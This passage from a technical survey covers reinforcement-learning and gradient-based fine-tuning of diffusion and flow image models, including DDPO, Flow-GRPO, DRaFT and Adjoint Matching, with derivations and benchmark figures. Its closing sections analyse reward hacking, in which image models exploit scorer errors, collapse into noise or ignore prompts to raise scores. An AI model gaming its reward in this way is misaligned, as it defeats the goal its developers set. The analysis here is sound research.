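Training should raise the average reward, so it needs the gradient of that average with respect to $\theta$. Write $\tau$ for a whole path $(x_T,\dots,x_0)$. Since $\nabla p=p\,\nabla\log p$,

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[r(x_0,c)] = \int r(x_0,c)\,\nabla_\theta p_\theta(\tau)\,d\tau = \mathbb{E}\left[r(x_0,c)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(\tau)\right].$$

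The probability of a path is the probability of its starting noise times that of every step. The starting noise doesn't depend on $\theta$, which leaves

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[r(x_0,c)] = \mathbb{E}\left[r(x_0,c)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\right].$$

For a Gaussian step, the gradient inside the sum points towards weights that would have put the mean $\mu_\theta$ closer to the $x_{t-1}$ that the sampler drew. A high reward for an image therefore reinforces every random deviation in the steps that produced it, including those that did not affect its quality. Only averaging over many images separates the useful deviations from the rest.

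The formula doesn't include the scorer's gradient, so the reward can be the size of a file or the output of a text-recognition program.

Subtracting a constant from the reward doesn't change the average gradient, because $\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta$ averages to zero, but it can greatly reduce the noise in the gradient estimate. Suppose two images for a prompt have rewards of 10.1 and 9.9. Without the subtraction, the update reinforces both almost equally. After subtracting 10, it reinforces the better one and discourages the other. *DPOK* trains a second network to predict the final reward from each noisy image, then subtracts that prediction instead of a constant. For the prompt "A dog on the moon", this raised the final ImageReward score from 0.86 to 1.51.

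### Importance ratios, clipping and normalisation

Generating images takes most of the time, so it pays to make several updates with each batch. After the first update, though, the batch comes from an outdated model, $p_{\text{old}}$. The importance ratio

$$\rho_t = \frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}{p_{\text{old}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}$$

corrects for this by giving more weight to steps that the current model would take more often. The correction becomes unreliable as the two models diverge, so most implementations clip it. With $A$ for the normalised reward of the finished image (its advantage), they maximise

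$$\min\big(\rho_t A,\;\text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big).$$

A step stops contributing once the model has made it more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ more likely if $A$ is positive, or less likely if $A$ is negative. Black and colleagues needed $\varepsilon=10^{-4}$, which is far smaller than is usual in RL, and *DPOK* uses the same value.

Clipping limits how far the model moves from the version that generated the latest batch. The updated model generates the next batch, and the limit is then measured from that model, so small moves can add up to any distance from the pretrained model.

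Normalising rewards corrects for differences between prompts. Nearly every image for an easy prompt gets a high reward, so raw rewards would mostly reflect which prompt the model was given. Black and colleagues keep a running mean and standard deviation of the rewards for each prompt, then subtract the mean from each reward and divide by the standard deviation.

### DDPO and DPOK

Black and colleagues tested their method, denoising diffusion policy optimisation (DDPO), on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 50 denoising steps and a guidance scale of 5. They used the guided model as the policy because training only the conditional prediction made the images deteriorate after one round. They suspected that each update left the guidance scale badly matched to the model.

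The experiments used four rewards. Two were based on the image's JPEG file size, which one model was trained to minimise and another to maximise, on prompts naming 398 animals. The third was the LAION aesthetic predictor's score, on prompts naming 45 common animals. For the fourth, the vision-language model LLaVA described each image, and a text-similarity measure compared the description with the prompt. Those prompts had the same 45 animals riding a bike, playing chess or washing dishes.

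On the file-size and aesthetic rewards, DDPO scored higher than reward-weighted regression, which repeats ordinary denoising training on the model's own images and gives more weight to those with high rewards. With DDPO, the model learned to make files smaller by removing backgrounds and smoothing what was left, and to raise its aesthetic scores by turning photo-like animals into artistic drawings.

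The pretrained model never produced a successful image for the prompt "a dolphin riding a bike", so there was no successful image to select. Training on all the prompts together still improved the model on prompts like this one, because what it learned from easier animals carried over. The gains in aesthetic score also extended to animals outside the training set and, to a lesser degree, to everyday objects.

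For the prompt "wolf", fine-tuning with DDPO raised the average aesthetic score from 5.95 to 6.63 using 20,000 reward queries. Universal guidance, which steers sampling using an estimate of the clean image, reached 6.14 and took almost two minutes per image instead of four seconds. DDPO did not penalize moving away from the pretrained model. Black and colleagues chose the last checkpoint before the images visibly deteriorated, because longer training could lead the model to exploit its reward.

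*DPOK*, from the same month, adds such a penalty. It fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 to raise ImageReward, mostly training a separate model for each of four prompts, such as "Four wolves in the park". It compared RL with supervised fine-tuning on 20,000 images that the pretrained model had generated in advance, weighted by reward. RL used the same number of images, but the model generated them as it trained. RL scored higher on ImageReward for all four prompts, and eight human raters preferred its images for both prompt-matching and quality.

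A model trained on fixed images can only learn to imitate the best images it had already generated, which would explain the difference. The gains were smaller when the model was trained on many prompts at once. Over 183 prompts from DrawBench, ImageReward rose from 0.13 to 0.58, while the aesthetic score, which the training didn't use, rose only from 5.31 to 5.35.

The same method corrected a bias from web data. Given the prompt "Four roses", the pretrained model tended to generate images of whiskey, because Four Roses is a whiskey brand. The fine-tuned model generated flowers, and the ImageReward score rose from −0.52 to 1.12.

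Black and colleagues later trained a single DDPO model on the four prompts without a KL penalty. It beat DPOK's published scores on all four, but the learning rates and other settings also differed, so this doesn't show that the penalty caused DPOK's lower scores. By 25,000 queries, the aesthetic score for the wolves prompt had begun to drop.

### Flow-GRPO

Flow-matching models normally use a deterministic sampler, which gives RL no alternatives to compare and no useful step probabilities. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) solves this by training with the equivalent random sampler from the first section, whose steps add noise of strength $\sigma_t$ and a compensating term along the score function.

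The two effects cancel exactly. On its own, the noise spreads the density $p_t$ of noisy images at the rate $\tfrac{\sigma_t^2}{2}\nabla^2p_t$. Because $\nabla p_t=p_t\nabla\log p_t$, this is the same as

$$\nabla\cdot\left(p_t\,\tfrac{\sigma_t^2}{2}\nabla\log p_t\right),$$

which is the rate at which a pull of $\tfrac{\sigma_t^2}{2}\nabla\log p_t$ concentrates the density again. Each step of size $h$ is now a draw from a Gaussian,

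$$x_{t-h}\sim N\left(x_t-h\left[v_\theta+\frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\big(x_t+(1-t)v_\theta\big)\right],\;\sigma_t^2h\right), \qquad \sigma_t=a\sqrt{\frac{t}{1-t}}.$$

The constant $a$ sets how much the model explores. The reward rose slowly at $a=0.1$. A value of 0.7 worked best, and raising it to 1.0 brought no further benefit. Far more noise ruined the images, so every reward was zero and the model learned nothing.

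The rest of the method comes from GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a technique for training language models. For each prompt, the model generates a group of images, 24 in these experiments. The advantage of image $i$ is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{24})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{24})}.$$

In a smaller group of four, the prompt might ask for a sign that says "OPEN", with a reward of one minus the share of letters that would need correcting. Rewards of 1, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5 give advantages of about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Every step in generating an image gets that image's advantage, and the update uses the clipped ratios above, minus a KL penalty. Comparing rewards within the group replaces the second network that other RL methods train to predict rewards.

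Liu and colleagues also generated the training images in 10 steps instead of the usual 40, which they kept for testing. This made training over four times faster without lowering the final reward. The 10-step images have blurred details and shifted colours, but training depends only on which images in a group are better. Using 5 steps didn't reliably help and sometimes slowed training.

The experiments fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which has 2.5 billion parameters. For composition the reward came from the GenEval checks. If the prompt asks for four giraffes and the image has three, for example, the counting reward is $1-\tfrac14=0.75$. These are the GenEval results, in per cent:

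| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 63 | 95 |
| Two objects | 78 | 99 |
| Counting | 50 | 95 |
| Colours | 81 | 92 |
| Position | 24 | 99 |
| Colours of two different objects | 52 | 86 |

Accuracy at rendering text rose from 59% to 92%. All of these figures come from new prompts, but they measure the reward that the training optimised, so results on tasks that the training didn't include are better evidence. After training to draw two to four objects, the model drew five or six correctly 48% of the time, up from 13%. On 20 kinds of object that weren't in the training prompts, the overall score rose from 64% to 90%.

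Results were more mixed on T2I-CompBench++, a separate test of composition. The score for relative position in the picture almost doubled, from 0.285 to 0.545, so the model had clearly learned something general about placing objects. Counting and colours improved moderately, and texture fell slightly, from 0.734 to 0.724.

These runs included the KL penalty, and without it image quality fell on both tasks.

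### What the KL penalty measures

The quantity to keep small is $\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta(x_0)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(x_0))$, the divergence between the finished images of the tuned model and those of the prior. It is out of reach for the same reason as the image probabilities. The divergence of a single step is easy. When two Gaussians have the same variance $\sigma^2$ and means $\mu_\theta$ and $\mu_{\text{ref}}$, the log of their density ratio is

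$$\frac{\lVert x-\mu_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2-\lVert x-\mu_\theta\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2},$$

and averaging over $x\sim N(\mu_\theta,\sigma^2)$ gives

$$\mathrm{KL}=\frac{\lVert\mu_\theta-\mu_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

Inserting the Flow-GRPO step turns this into a weighted squared difference between the velocities that the two models predict for the same noisy image:

$$\mathrm{KL}_t=\frac h2\left(\frac1{\sigma_t}+\frac{\sigma_t(1-t)}{2t}\right)^2\lVert v_\theta-v_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2 = \frac h2\left(\frac1a+\frac a2\right)^2\frac{1-t}{t}\;\lVert v_\theta-v_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2 .$$

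The second form uses the noise schedule above. A given change in velocity is penalized 81 times as much at $t=0.1$, where the image is nearly finished, as at $t=0.9$, where it is mostly noise. The penalty therefore discourages departures from the prior much more strongly when the model is adding detail than when it is laying out the scene. This weighting suits a reward for composition, though nobody seems to have chosen it for that reason.

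Adding up the steps gives the divergence between whole paths, because the log-probability of a path is the sum over its steps. The chain rule for KL then splits this total into two parts:

$$\sum_t\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}_t\right]=\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x_0)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(x_0)\big)+\mathbb{E}_{x_0\sim p_\theta}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\tau\mid x_0)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(\tau\mid x_0)\big)\right].$$

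The last term measures how much the two models differ in the routes they take to the same image. It can't be negative, so the sum is an upper bound on the divergence between the models' distributions of finished images. *DPOK* proves this bound as a lemma. A small sum therefore guarantees that the two distributions are still nearly the same, but they can also be the same when the sum is large, since the models may differ only in their routes.

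A one-dimensional sampler with a single step shows that the penalty can be large even when the distribution of outputs hasn't changed. The starting noise $x_1$ and the fresh noise $z$ are independent, and both are $N(0,1)$. The pretrained model outputs $0.8x_1+0.6z$, and the tuned one outputs $-0.8x_1+0.6z$. Both produce $N(0,1)$, so tuning has changed only which noise leads to which output. But given $x_1$, the means differ by $1.6x_1$ and the variance of the step is 0.36, so the penalty averages $1.6^2/(2\times0.36)$, or about 3.6 nats.

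Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, object that the usual penalty constrains how the model samples, whereas diversity and faithfulness to the prior are properties of what it generates. The size of the penalty also depends on the sampler. The same difference in velocity produces a penalty about 32 times as large at $a=0.1$ as at $a=0.7$, and with no noise the divergence between paths is infinite.

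In practice the bound is looser still:

- Changing the weights affects the penalty directly and also through the noisy images that the model goes on to visit. *DPOK* leaves the second effect out of its gradient to save computation. The update then pulls the model towards the prior wherever it happens to be, but doesn't steer it away from places where the two disagree.
- Flow-GRPO computes the penalty for the 10-step random sampler. Its example images come from the 40-step deterministic sampler, to which the bound doesn't strictly apply.
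- Dividing rewards by the group's standard deviation $s$ changes what $\beta$ means. Maximising $r/s-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}$ is the same as maximising $r-\beta s\,\mathrm{KL}$, so the weight in units of the original reward is $\beta s$. Liu and colleagues set $\beta=0.04$ for composition and text. That amounts to 0.01 for a group with a standard deviation of 0.25, and to 0.002 if the spread falls to 0.05. The penalty weakens as the images in a group become more equal in reward, which is likely to happen late in training.

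### Training on re-noised images

*DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues against treating denoising as a chain of decisions. This approach requires storing whole sampling paths and using a random sampler that is less accurate than the best deterministic ones. It also adjusts each step separately, so the intermediate images may no longer be noised versions of the final ones. Pretraining established that relationship, and both the clean estimate and the choice between samplers depend on it.

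Their method, DiffusionNFT, needs only the finished images and their rewards. Each round goes as follows:

1. Generate a group of images per prompt with any sampler, using a slowly updated copy of the model with velocity $v_{\text{old}}$.
2. Convert each reward to a weight $w$ between 0 and 1. An image of average reward for its prompt gets 0.5.
3. Add fresh noise to each image $x_0$, as in pretraining: $x_t=(1-t)x_0+t\epsilon$.
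4. Form two velocities on opposite sides of the old one, $v^{\pm}=v_{\text{old}}\pm b\,(v_\theta-v_{\text{old}})$, where $b$ is a constant.
5. Update $\theta$ to reduce $w\lVert v^+-(\epsilon-x_0)\rVert^2+(1-w)\lVert v^--(\epsilon-x_0)\rVert^2$.

A good image pulls $v^+$ towards the velocity that would recreate it, and $v_\theta$ moves the same way. A bad image pulls $v^-$ towards itself, which pushes $v_\theta$ in the opposite direction. Setting the derivative to zero for a given $x_t$ yields the best possible answer,

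$$v_\theta=v_{\text{old}}+\frac2b\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(w,\;\epsilon-x_0\mid x_t\big).$$

Differentiating $\mathbb{E}[w\mid x_t]$ by Bayes' rule shows that this is the same as adding $\tfrac2b\nabla\mathbb{E}[w\mid x_t]$ to the score function. DiffusionNFT therefore stores a form of reward guidance in the weights, using the average reward of the possible finished images instead of the soft value. Zheng and colleagues draw a similar parallel with classifier-free guidance.

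Without the second term of the loss, which uses the bad images, rewards collapsed almost immediately. Reward-weighted regression never uses negative weights, so it imitates good images without moving away from bad ones. This may explain why it did poorly compared with DDPO and, in tests by Liu and colleagues, with Flow-GRPO.

In direct comparisons on single rewards, DiffusionNFT trained 3 to 25 times faster than Flow-GRPO. Its GenEval score rose from 0.24 to 0.98 in about 1,000 iterations, while Flow-GRPO took over 5,000 to reach 0.95. The starting score was low because Zheng and colleagues switched off classifier-free guidance. The same pretrained model scores 0.63 with guidance, so part of the rise only replaces what guidance would have supplied. The finished model no longer needs guidance, which halves the number of network runs per step.

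They also trained one model on five rewards together: GenEval, text recognition, PickScore, CLIP similarity and HPSv2.1. The held-out aesthetic score rose from 5.36 for the guided pretrained model to 6.01, and ImageReward rose from 0.85 to 1.49. These gains are encouraging, but the aesthetic predictor shares its CLIP base with three of the training scorers.

The loss compares the new model with a recent copy of itself. The published pseudocode has no term for the distance from the pretrained model, so the rewards can move the model further away over successive rounds without penalty. How quickly the copy is updated affects stability. When the copy always matched the latest model, training was fast at first and then collapsed. *MeanFlowNFT* (2026) extends the method to generators that learn an average velocity over a stretch of the path, rather than the velocity at a single point.

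RAM, which Bergmeister and colleagues introduced in 2026, combines re-noised images with a pull towards the prior. As Passaro and colleagues describe it, each update moves $v_\theta$ in the direction

$$\beta\,(v_{\text{ref}}-v_\theta)+\frac1\alpha\,A\,\big(\epsilon-x_0-v_{\text{old}}\big),$$

where $A$ is the advantage within the group and $1/\alpha$ scales the reward's influence. Images with negative advantages push the model away, as in DiffusionNFT. The updates balance when

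$$v_\theta=v_{\text{ref}}+\frac{1}{\alpha\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[A\,(\epsilon-x_0-v_{\text{old}})\mid x_t\right],$$

so the pretrained model stays in the equation however many rounds the training lasts. The pull corresponds to a plain squared difference in velocity. Without the weights from the Gaussian steps, the size of that difference no longer directly bounds the divergence between finished images.

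Passaro and colleagues say that methods in this family are reported to be up to about 50 times faster than methods that follow the denoising steps, citing DiffusionNFT, RAM and one other method together. In their own experiments on GenEval and text rendering, an extension of RAM trained 36 to 41 times faster than Flow-GRPO, though slightly slower than RAM itself.

### Learning from preference pairs

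Diffusion-DPO, which Wallace and colleagues published in 2024, does without a separate scorer. It takes the first section's formula for the reward in terms of the tilted distribution and inserts it into the Bradley–Terry model. The unknown constant $Z$ cancels, so the diffusion model can learn directly from pairs in which people preferred $x_w$ to $x_l$, by minimising

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x_w)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_w)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x_l)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_l)}\right).$$

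The prior remains in the loss through the two ratios. The image probabilities are again intractable, so the method replaces them with bounds based on the denoising error. Zheng and colleagues point out that this biases the result. The standard version also learns from a fixed set of pairs, which may look less and less like the model's own images as it trains. Liu and colleagues tested a flow-matching version that kept generating new pairs from the highest- and lowest-reward images in each group. It did better than the version whose pairs all came from the pretrained model and came second to Flow-GRPO, but it again needs a scorer to pick the pairs. Training could also collapse when $\beta$ was too small.

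## What changes when the scorer's gradient is used for training?

Policy gradients use only the number that the scorer outputs. Most scorers are neural networks, so they can also supply the gradient of the reward with respect to every pixel. The sampler's steps are differentiable too, so backpropagation can carry that gradient from the finished image to the model's weights. In small experiments, training with this gradient reaches a given reward much faster than reinforcement learning, but the model may also learn to exploit the scorer's mistakes sooner.

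### Differentiating through the sampler

Write one step of a deterministic sampler as $x_{t-1}=f_\theta(x_t)$. The finished image then depends only on the weights, the prompt and the starting noise, and

$$\nabla_\theta\, r(x_0)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla r(x_0)^\top\,\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial x_{t-1}}\,\frac{\partial f_\theta(x_t)}{\partial\theta}.$$

The middle factor is the product of the Jacobians of all the later steps.

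A one-step model shows why training with the reward's gradient needs fewer samples. Suppose the model outputs $x=\theta+z$, a list of $d$ numbers with $z\sim N(0,I)$, and the reward is $g^\top x$. Differentiating the reward gives the exact gradient, $g$, from a single image. The policy gradient estimate from one image, with the average reward subtracted, is $(g^\top z)\,z$. This also averages to $g$, but its variance is $(d+1)\lVert g\rVert^2$, so it takes about $d$ images to reduce the error to the size of the gradient. Real rewards aren't linear, and the advantage in practice is smaller.

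Training with the scorer's gradient takes a lot of memory, because backpropagation needs the network's internal activations at every step. *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) puts the requirement at about 1 TB for Stable Diffusion with 50 steps. Training only small low-rank matrices added to each layer (LoRA) halved that, and recomputing activations instead of storing them brought it down to 15 GB, which fits on one processor.

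The methods differ mainly in how much of the sampling chain they differentiate through. *ImageReward* introduced the first, ReFL. Prabhudesai and colleagues followed with AlignProp, and Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) introduced DRaFT in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*.

| Method | What the scorer rates | What the gradient passes through |
|---|---|---|
| ReFL | the clean estimate at a random late step | the network run that made the estimate |
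| DRaFT | the finished image | every step |
| DRaFT-K | the finished image | the last $K$ steps |
| DRaFT-LV | the finished image and re-noised copies of it | the last step, once per copy |
| AlignProp | the finished image | a random number of steps, from 0 to 50 |

DRaFT-LV ("low variance") adds a little fresh noise to the finished image, denoises it in one step and scores it again. With two noised copies of each image, it trained the model about twice as fast as DRaFT-1 and used roughly 10% more computation.

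Backpropagating through the whole sampling chain worked badly in both studies. Clark and colleagues found that the gradients explode as they pass through more sampling steps. When they trained on HPSv2, their model's score rose from 0.270 to 0.303 with backpropagation through all 50 steps, to 0.347 with backpropagation through only the last step, and to 0.354 with DRaFT-LV. In AlignProp's experiments, backpropagating through the whole chain made the model generate the same image for every prompt within two epochs.

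The studies' results on short chains conflict. Prabhudesai and colleagues got a lower reward with $K=1$ than with $K=10$, and the highest with a random $K$. Clark and colleagues found that performance fell once $K$ exceeded 10. The training settings differ too much to tell why.

### The 2023 comparisons with DDPO

Clark and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on DDPO's 45 animal prompts, with the aesthetic predictor as the reward. They report that DRaFT maximised the score more than 200 times faster than DDPO, which reached 7.4 after 50,000 reward queries. The DDPO score comes from a rerun by DDPO's first author, because the aesthetic-reward code used for the original paper's results had a bug.

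Prabhudesai and colleagues measured a smaller gap. On identical hardware, AlignProp took 48 minutes to reach an HPSv2 score that took DDPO about 23 hours. Human raters preferred AlignProp's image quality to DDPO's in 82% of 500 responses.

The images became less varied as rewards rose. In Clark and colleagues' experiments with the animal prompts, the images improved at first, then became near-copies of one high-reward picture. Randomly disabling up to 95% of the units in the aesthetic predictor during training didn't prevent this. Adding a reward for differences between images in a batch increased variety, but it lowered the aesthetic score and could make the pictures overly stylised.

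Clark and colleagues also checked whether gains on one scorer carry over to another. Training a DRaFT-LV model on PickScore raised its HPSv2 score from 0.270 to 0.287, about a fifth of the gain from training on HPSv2 directly. They describe this as transferring fairly well. A fifth is a small share for two scorers fine-tuned from the same CLIP network, although some of the difference must reflect what each was trained to score highly.

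Clark and colleagues compared three ways to limit overfitting: early stopping, a KL penalty, and scaling down the LoRA matrices after training, which moves the weights back towards the pretrained model. Scaling gave the highest PickScore for a given HPSv2 score. The KL penalty covered only the last denoising step, so the result is only weak evidence of how a penalty on the whole denoising path would perform.

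### Does gradient access make hacking easier?

Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, suggest that it does. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2 to raise ImageReward, using 1.5 million prompts from real users and 128 processors. Their method combines a clipped policy gradient like DDPO's with the ordinary denoising loss on real images. They reimplemented four other methods, including ReFL and DRaFT-LV, and trained each until its reward levelled off or training diverged.

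Human raters then compared images for 400 prompts, with five raters per comparison. They preferred the policy-gradient model to the original in 80.3% of cases. The scores below are for prompts from the same source as the training set.

| Method | Uses the scorer's gradient? | ImageReward | Aesthetic score | Human rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | no | 0.845 | 5.918 | 1 |
| Reward-weighted training | no | 0.438 | 5.821 | 2 |
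| DRaFT-LV | yes | 0.818 | 5.645 | 3 |
| ReFL | yes | 1.290 | 5.845 | 4 |
| RAFT (trains on its own best images) | no | 0.338 | 5.881 | 5 |

ReFL had by far the highest reward but ranked fourth in human evaluation. Zhang and colleagues observed that both ReFL and DRaFT produced over-detailed images with high-frequency noise. They hypothesise that direct access to the scorer's gradient makes such methods more prone to reward hacking.

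The comparison can't establish this, because much else varied:

- The policy-gradient model also trained on 12 million real images that the aesthetic predictor had rated highly. DRaFT had no such term. When Zhang and colleagues removed it from their own method, that model also produced grainy artifacts and less realistic pictures.
- ReFL did train on the real images, but it reached a much higher reward than the policy gradient. It may have hacked more because it optimised further.
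- DRaFT trained LoRA matrices with a learning rate 25 times that of the policy gradient and less than a fifth of its batch size.

The most informative comparison is between DRaFT and the policy gradient, because they ended at nearly the same ImageReward. People preferred the policy gradient's images, but the extra training data could explain that. In AlignProp's study, people preferred the gradient-based method, so in both studies the preferred method was the one developed by the team reporting the result.

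Theory gives only a weak reason to expect a difference. With the same random sampler and no truncation, the policy gradient and the gradient computed through the scorer are equal on average, so they push the model in the same direction. The policy gradient is much noisier, which could hide a reward that depends on tiny coordinated changes to many pixels, but only until the model has trained on enough images.

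The noise could also come from truncation, since ReFL and DRaFT-LV take gradients only at late steps. Prabhudesai and colleagues switched off the tuned weights for parts of the sampling run and found that early steps mostly determine the content and late steps the fine detail. A fair test would give both kinds of method the same penalty and trainable weights, then compare their images at equal reward. If gradients are the problem, one option is to make the scorer less sensitive to small changes.

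### Why a KL penalty can miss the tilted distribution

DRaFT and AlignProp explicitly target only the highest reward. *Adjoint Matching* (Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues, 2024) shows that adding a KL penalty on the denoising steps usually doesn't produce the tilted distribution, even though that distribution is the best trade-off between reward and KL.

They treat fine-tuning as a problem in stochastic optimal control, the theory of steering a random process at the lowest cost. The process is the pretrained sampler, and the control $u_t$ is an extra push at each moment, multiplied by the noise strength $\sigma_t$. The aim is to maximise

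$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x_0)-\frac\beta2\int_0^1\lVert u_t\rVert^2\,dt\right].$$

The integral term equals $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the tuned and pretrained paths from the same starting noise. It is the continuous version of the penalty in *DPOK* and Flow-GRPO.

The control can't change the starting noise $x_1$, which still comes from a standard Gaussian. The best it can do is tilt the images separately for each $x_1$:

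$$p(x_1,x_0)=p_{\text{ref}}(x_1,x_0)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x_0)-V_1(x_1)}{\beta}\right).$$

Here $V_1(x_1)$ is the soft value of the starting noise under the pretrained sampler. If some noises lead to better images than others, $V_1$ varies and the finished images don't follow the tilted distribution.

Suppose the starting noise alone determines whether the pretrained model draws a cat or a dog, with equal probability, and the scorer rewards only cats. The tilted distribution has more cats than dogs, but the penalised model still draws dogs half the time at every $\beta$, because drawing a cat from a noise that gives a dog would make the KL divergence infinite. With a fully deterministic sampler, the starting noise determines the whole image, so the ideal penalised model is the pretrained one.

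In the Gaussian example, with prior $N(0,1)$ and reward $r(x)=x$, let $\rho$ be the correlation between the starting noise and the final number. Given $x_1$, the pretrained sampler produces $N(\rho x_1,\,1-\rho^2)$. Tilting shifts this by $(1-\rho^2)/\beta$, and averaging over $x_1$ gives

$$N\left(\frac{1-\rho^2}{\beta},\;1\right)$$

instead of $N(1/\beta,1)$. For flow matching on the straight path with constant noise $\sigma_t=1$, $\rho$ is $e^{-\pi/4}$, or about 0.46, so the shift is 79% of what it should be.

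### The memoryless schedule and Adjoint Matching

The bias disappears if the finished image is independent of the starting noise, because $V_1$ is then constant. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues achieve this by adding a lot of noise early in sampling and little near the end. On the straight path, their memoryless schedule is

$$\sigma_t=\sqrt{\frac{2t}{1-t}}.$$

Flow-GRPO's schedule has the same shape, with $a=0.7$ in place of $\sqrt2$. Both schedules are infinite at $t=1$, so a real sampler has to start slightly below it. Starting the Gaussian example at $t=0.99$ leaves a correlation of about 0.32 with Flow-GRPO's schedule and 0.01 with the memoryless one. The random diffusion sampler from the first section is already memoryless, apart from a similarly small correlation.

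Some other schedules also make the final sample independent of the starting noise as the step size approaches zero. But Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that only this schedule yields a tuned velocity that works with any sampler afterwards, including the deterministic one, so the added noise is needed only during training. With this schedule, the sampler exactly reverses the noising process, so the tuned network learns the true velocity for the tilted distribution.

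Any control algorithm could then do the optimisation. Theirs, Adjoint Matching, turns it into regression:

1. Generate images from the current model with the memoryless schedule, and store the paths.
2. Compute the scorer's gradient at each finished image, $g_0=\nabla r(x_0)/\beta$.
3. Carry it back along the path through the Jacobians of the pretrained model's steps, which gives a vector $g_t$ at each noise level.
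4. Update the weights to reduce $\sum_t\left\lVert\frac{2}{\sigma_t}(v_\theta-v_{\text{ref}})+\sigma_t\,g_t\right\rVert^2$, treating the paths and $g_t$ as fixed.

The loss is zero when $v_\theta=v_{\text{ref}}-\frac{t}{1-t}\,g_t$. Many paths can pass through the same $x_t$, so the network learns an average over them. At the optimum, this average is the exact guidance term $\frac1\beta\nabla V_t$. The target includes the pretrained velocity $v_{\text{ref}}$ throughout training.

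DRaFT backpropagates the scorer's gradient through the model it is fine-tuning. Adjoint Matching backpropagates it through the frozen pretrained model, which leaves out some terms of the true gradient. Those terms average to zero at the optimum, and Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that the optimum is the only stationary point of the expected loss.

In a one-dimensional test, constant noise led to biased distributions, while the memoryless schedule recovered the tilted distribution. On text-to-image models, the paper reports that images were more realistic, matched prompts better and scored higher on human-preference scorers not used in training, and that they largely kept their variety. The held-out scores are the most relevant of these results to reward hacking.

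With a flawed scorer, though, the exact target isn't always the better result. In the Gaussian example with true quality $x-x^2/4$, the tilted distribution at $\beta=1/4$ has an average quality of $-0.25$, the same as the prior. The biased version with constant noise has a mean of 3.17 instead of 4, and its average quality is 0.41. The bias acts like a larger $\beta$, so switching to an unbiased method while keeping the old $\beta$ may strengthen the optimisation.

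### Successors in 2026

*Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026) extends the regression loss to arbitrary noise schedules. Developers can therefore choose from more samplers during training, but the guarantee that training reaches the tilted distribution depends on the memoryless schedule.

In *WTF?!*, Mammadov, Huang and colleagues (2026) keep the sampler deterministic and replace the KL divergence with a penalty on the squared size of the change to the pretrained velocity. The best tuned model maps each starting noise to the endpoint with the best balance of reward and penalty. This moves individual images towards higher reward, whereas a KL tilt makes high-reward images more common.

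The method works on flow maps, networks that jump between distant noise levels in one run, so training doesn't have to simulate every step. Mammadov and colleagues report that it reaches the same reward with up to 47 times less computation than methods that use the scorer's gradient, and up to 280 times less than methods that use only the scorer's output, with similar or greater variety. Backpropagating directly through their objective failed because the long jumps learned to raise the reward but the underlying velocity didn't learn the matching path, so they train on estimated value gradients instead.

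The new transport penalty protects against reward hacking differently than a KL penalty does. Suppose the prior generates only numbers very close to $-1$ or $1$, and the reward is $x$. A moderate KL tilt makes numbers near $1$ more common but still generates almost nothing in between. Moving a sample from $-1$ to $-0.9$ incurs only a small transport penalty, even though the prior almost never generates $-0.9$. For images, such a small move could improve the picture or add a faint pattern that only the scorer responds to.

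## What does reward hacking look like in image models?

Researchers use "reward hacking" for at least three problems. A model can exploit an error in its scorer, so that worse images get higher scores. It can also lose variety while each image still looks good. The reward may also measure only part of what people want, leaving the rest unoptimized even if the scorer makes no mistakes. A more accurate scorer fixes only the first problem, so it helps to distinguish the three, although many documented cases mix them.

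### Rewards that leave out part of the goal

File size is the clearest example because a computer can measure it exactly. Black and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 with DDPO to produce images with the largest possible JPEG files. The model added sharp edges and fine noise, which JPEG compresses badly, and with more training it produced only noise. Noise does make large files, so the reward measured file size correctly, but it didn't require the image to show anything. The same omission explains why DDPO removed backgrounds when the reward favoured small files.

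The aesthetic predictor leaves out the prompt. *PRDP* (2024) reports what happened when DDPO optimised this predictor for 250 epochs, with the names of 45 common animals as prompts. The model ended up ignoring the prompts and generating similar images for all of them. The predictor may have judged the beauty of each picture correctly, but it had no way to check which animal the user wanted. (The paper's own method, which includes a KL term, kept the animals recognisable.)

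*PRDP* also reports a failure that it attributes to unstable training. When DDPO trained on over 100,000 prompts with HPSv2 as the reward, it produced irrelevant pictures and sometimes meaningless noise. Bad images are evidence of reward hacking only if the reward went up, and here the HPSv2 score on training prompts fell from 0.269 to 0.246.

Rule-based rewards can be just as incomplete. When He and colleagues used Flow-GRPO to optimise a text-recognition reward, with prompts such as a storefront with a given word written on it, the resulting images were noisy and unrealistic, with blurry backgrounds. *Reward Score Matching* (2026) found a milder side effect when training on GenEval, with PickScore falling slightly late in training. The paper attributes this to GenEval's object detector, which favours simple, unambiguous pictures, while PickScore also reflects how attractive an image is.

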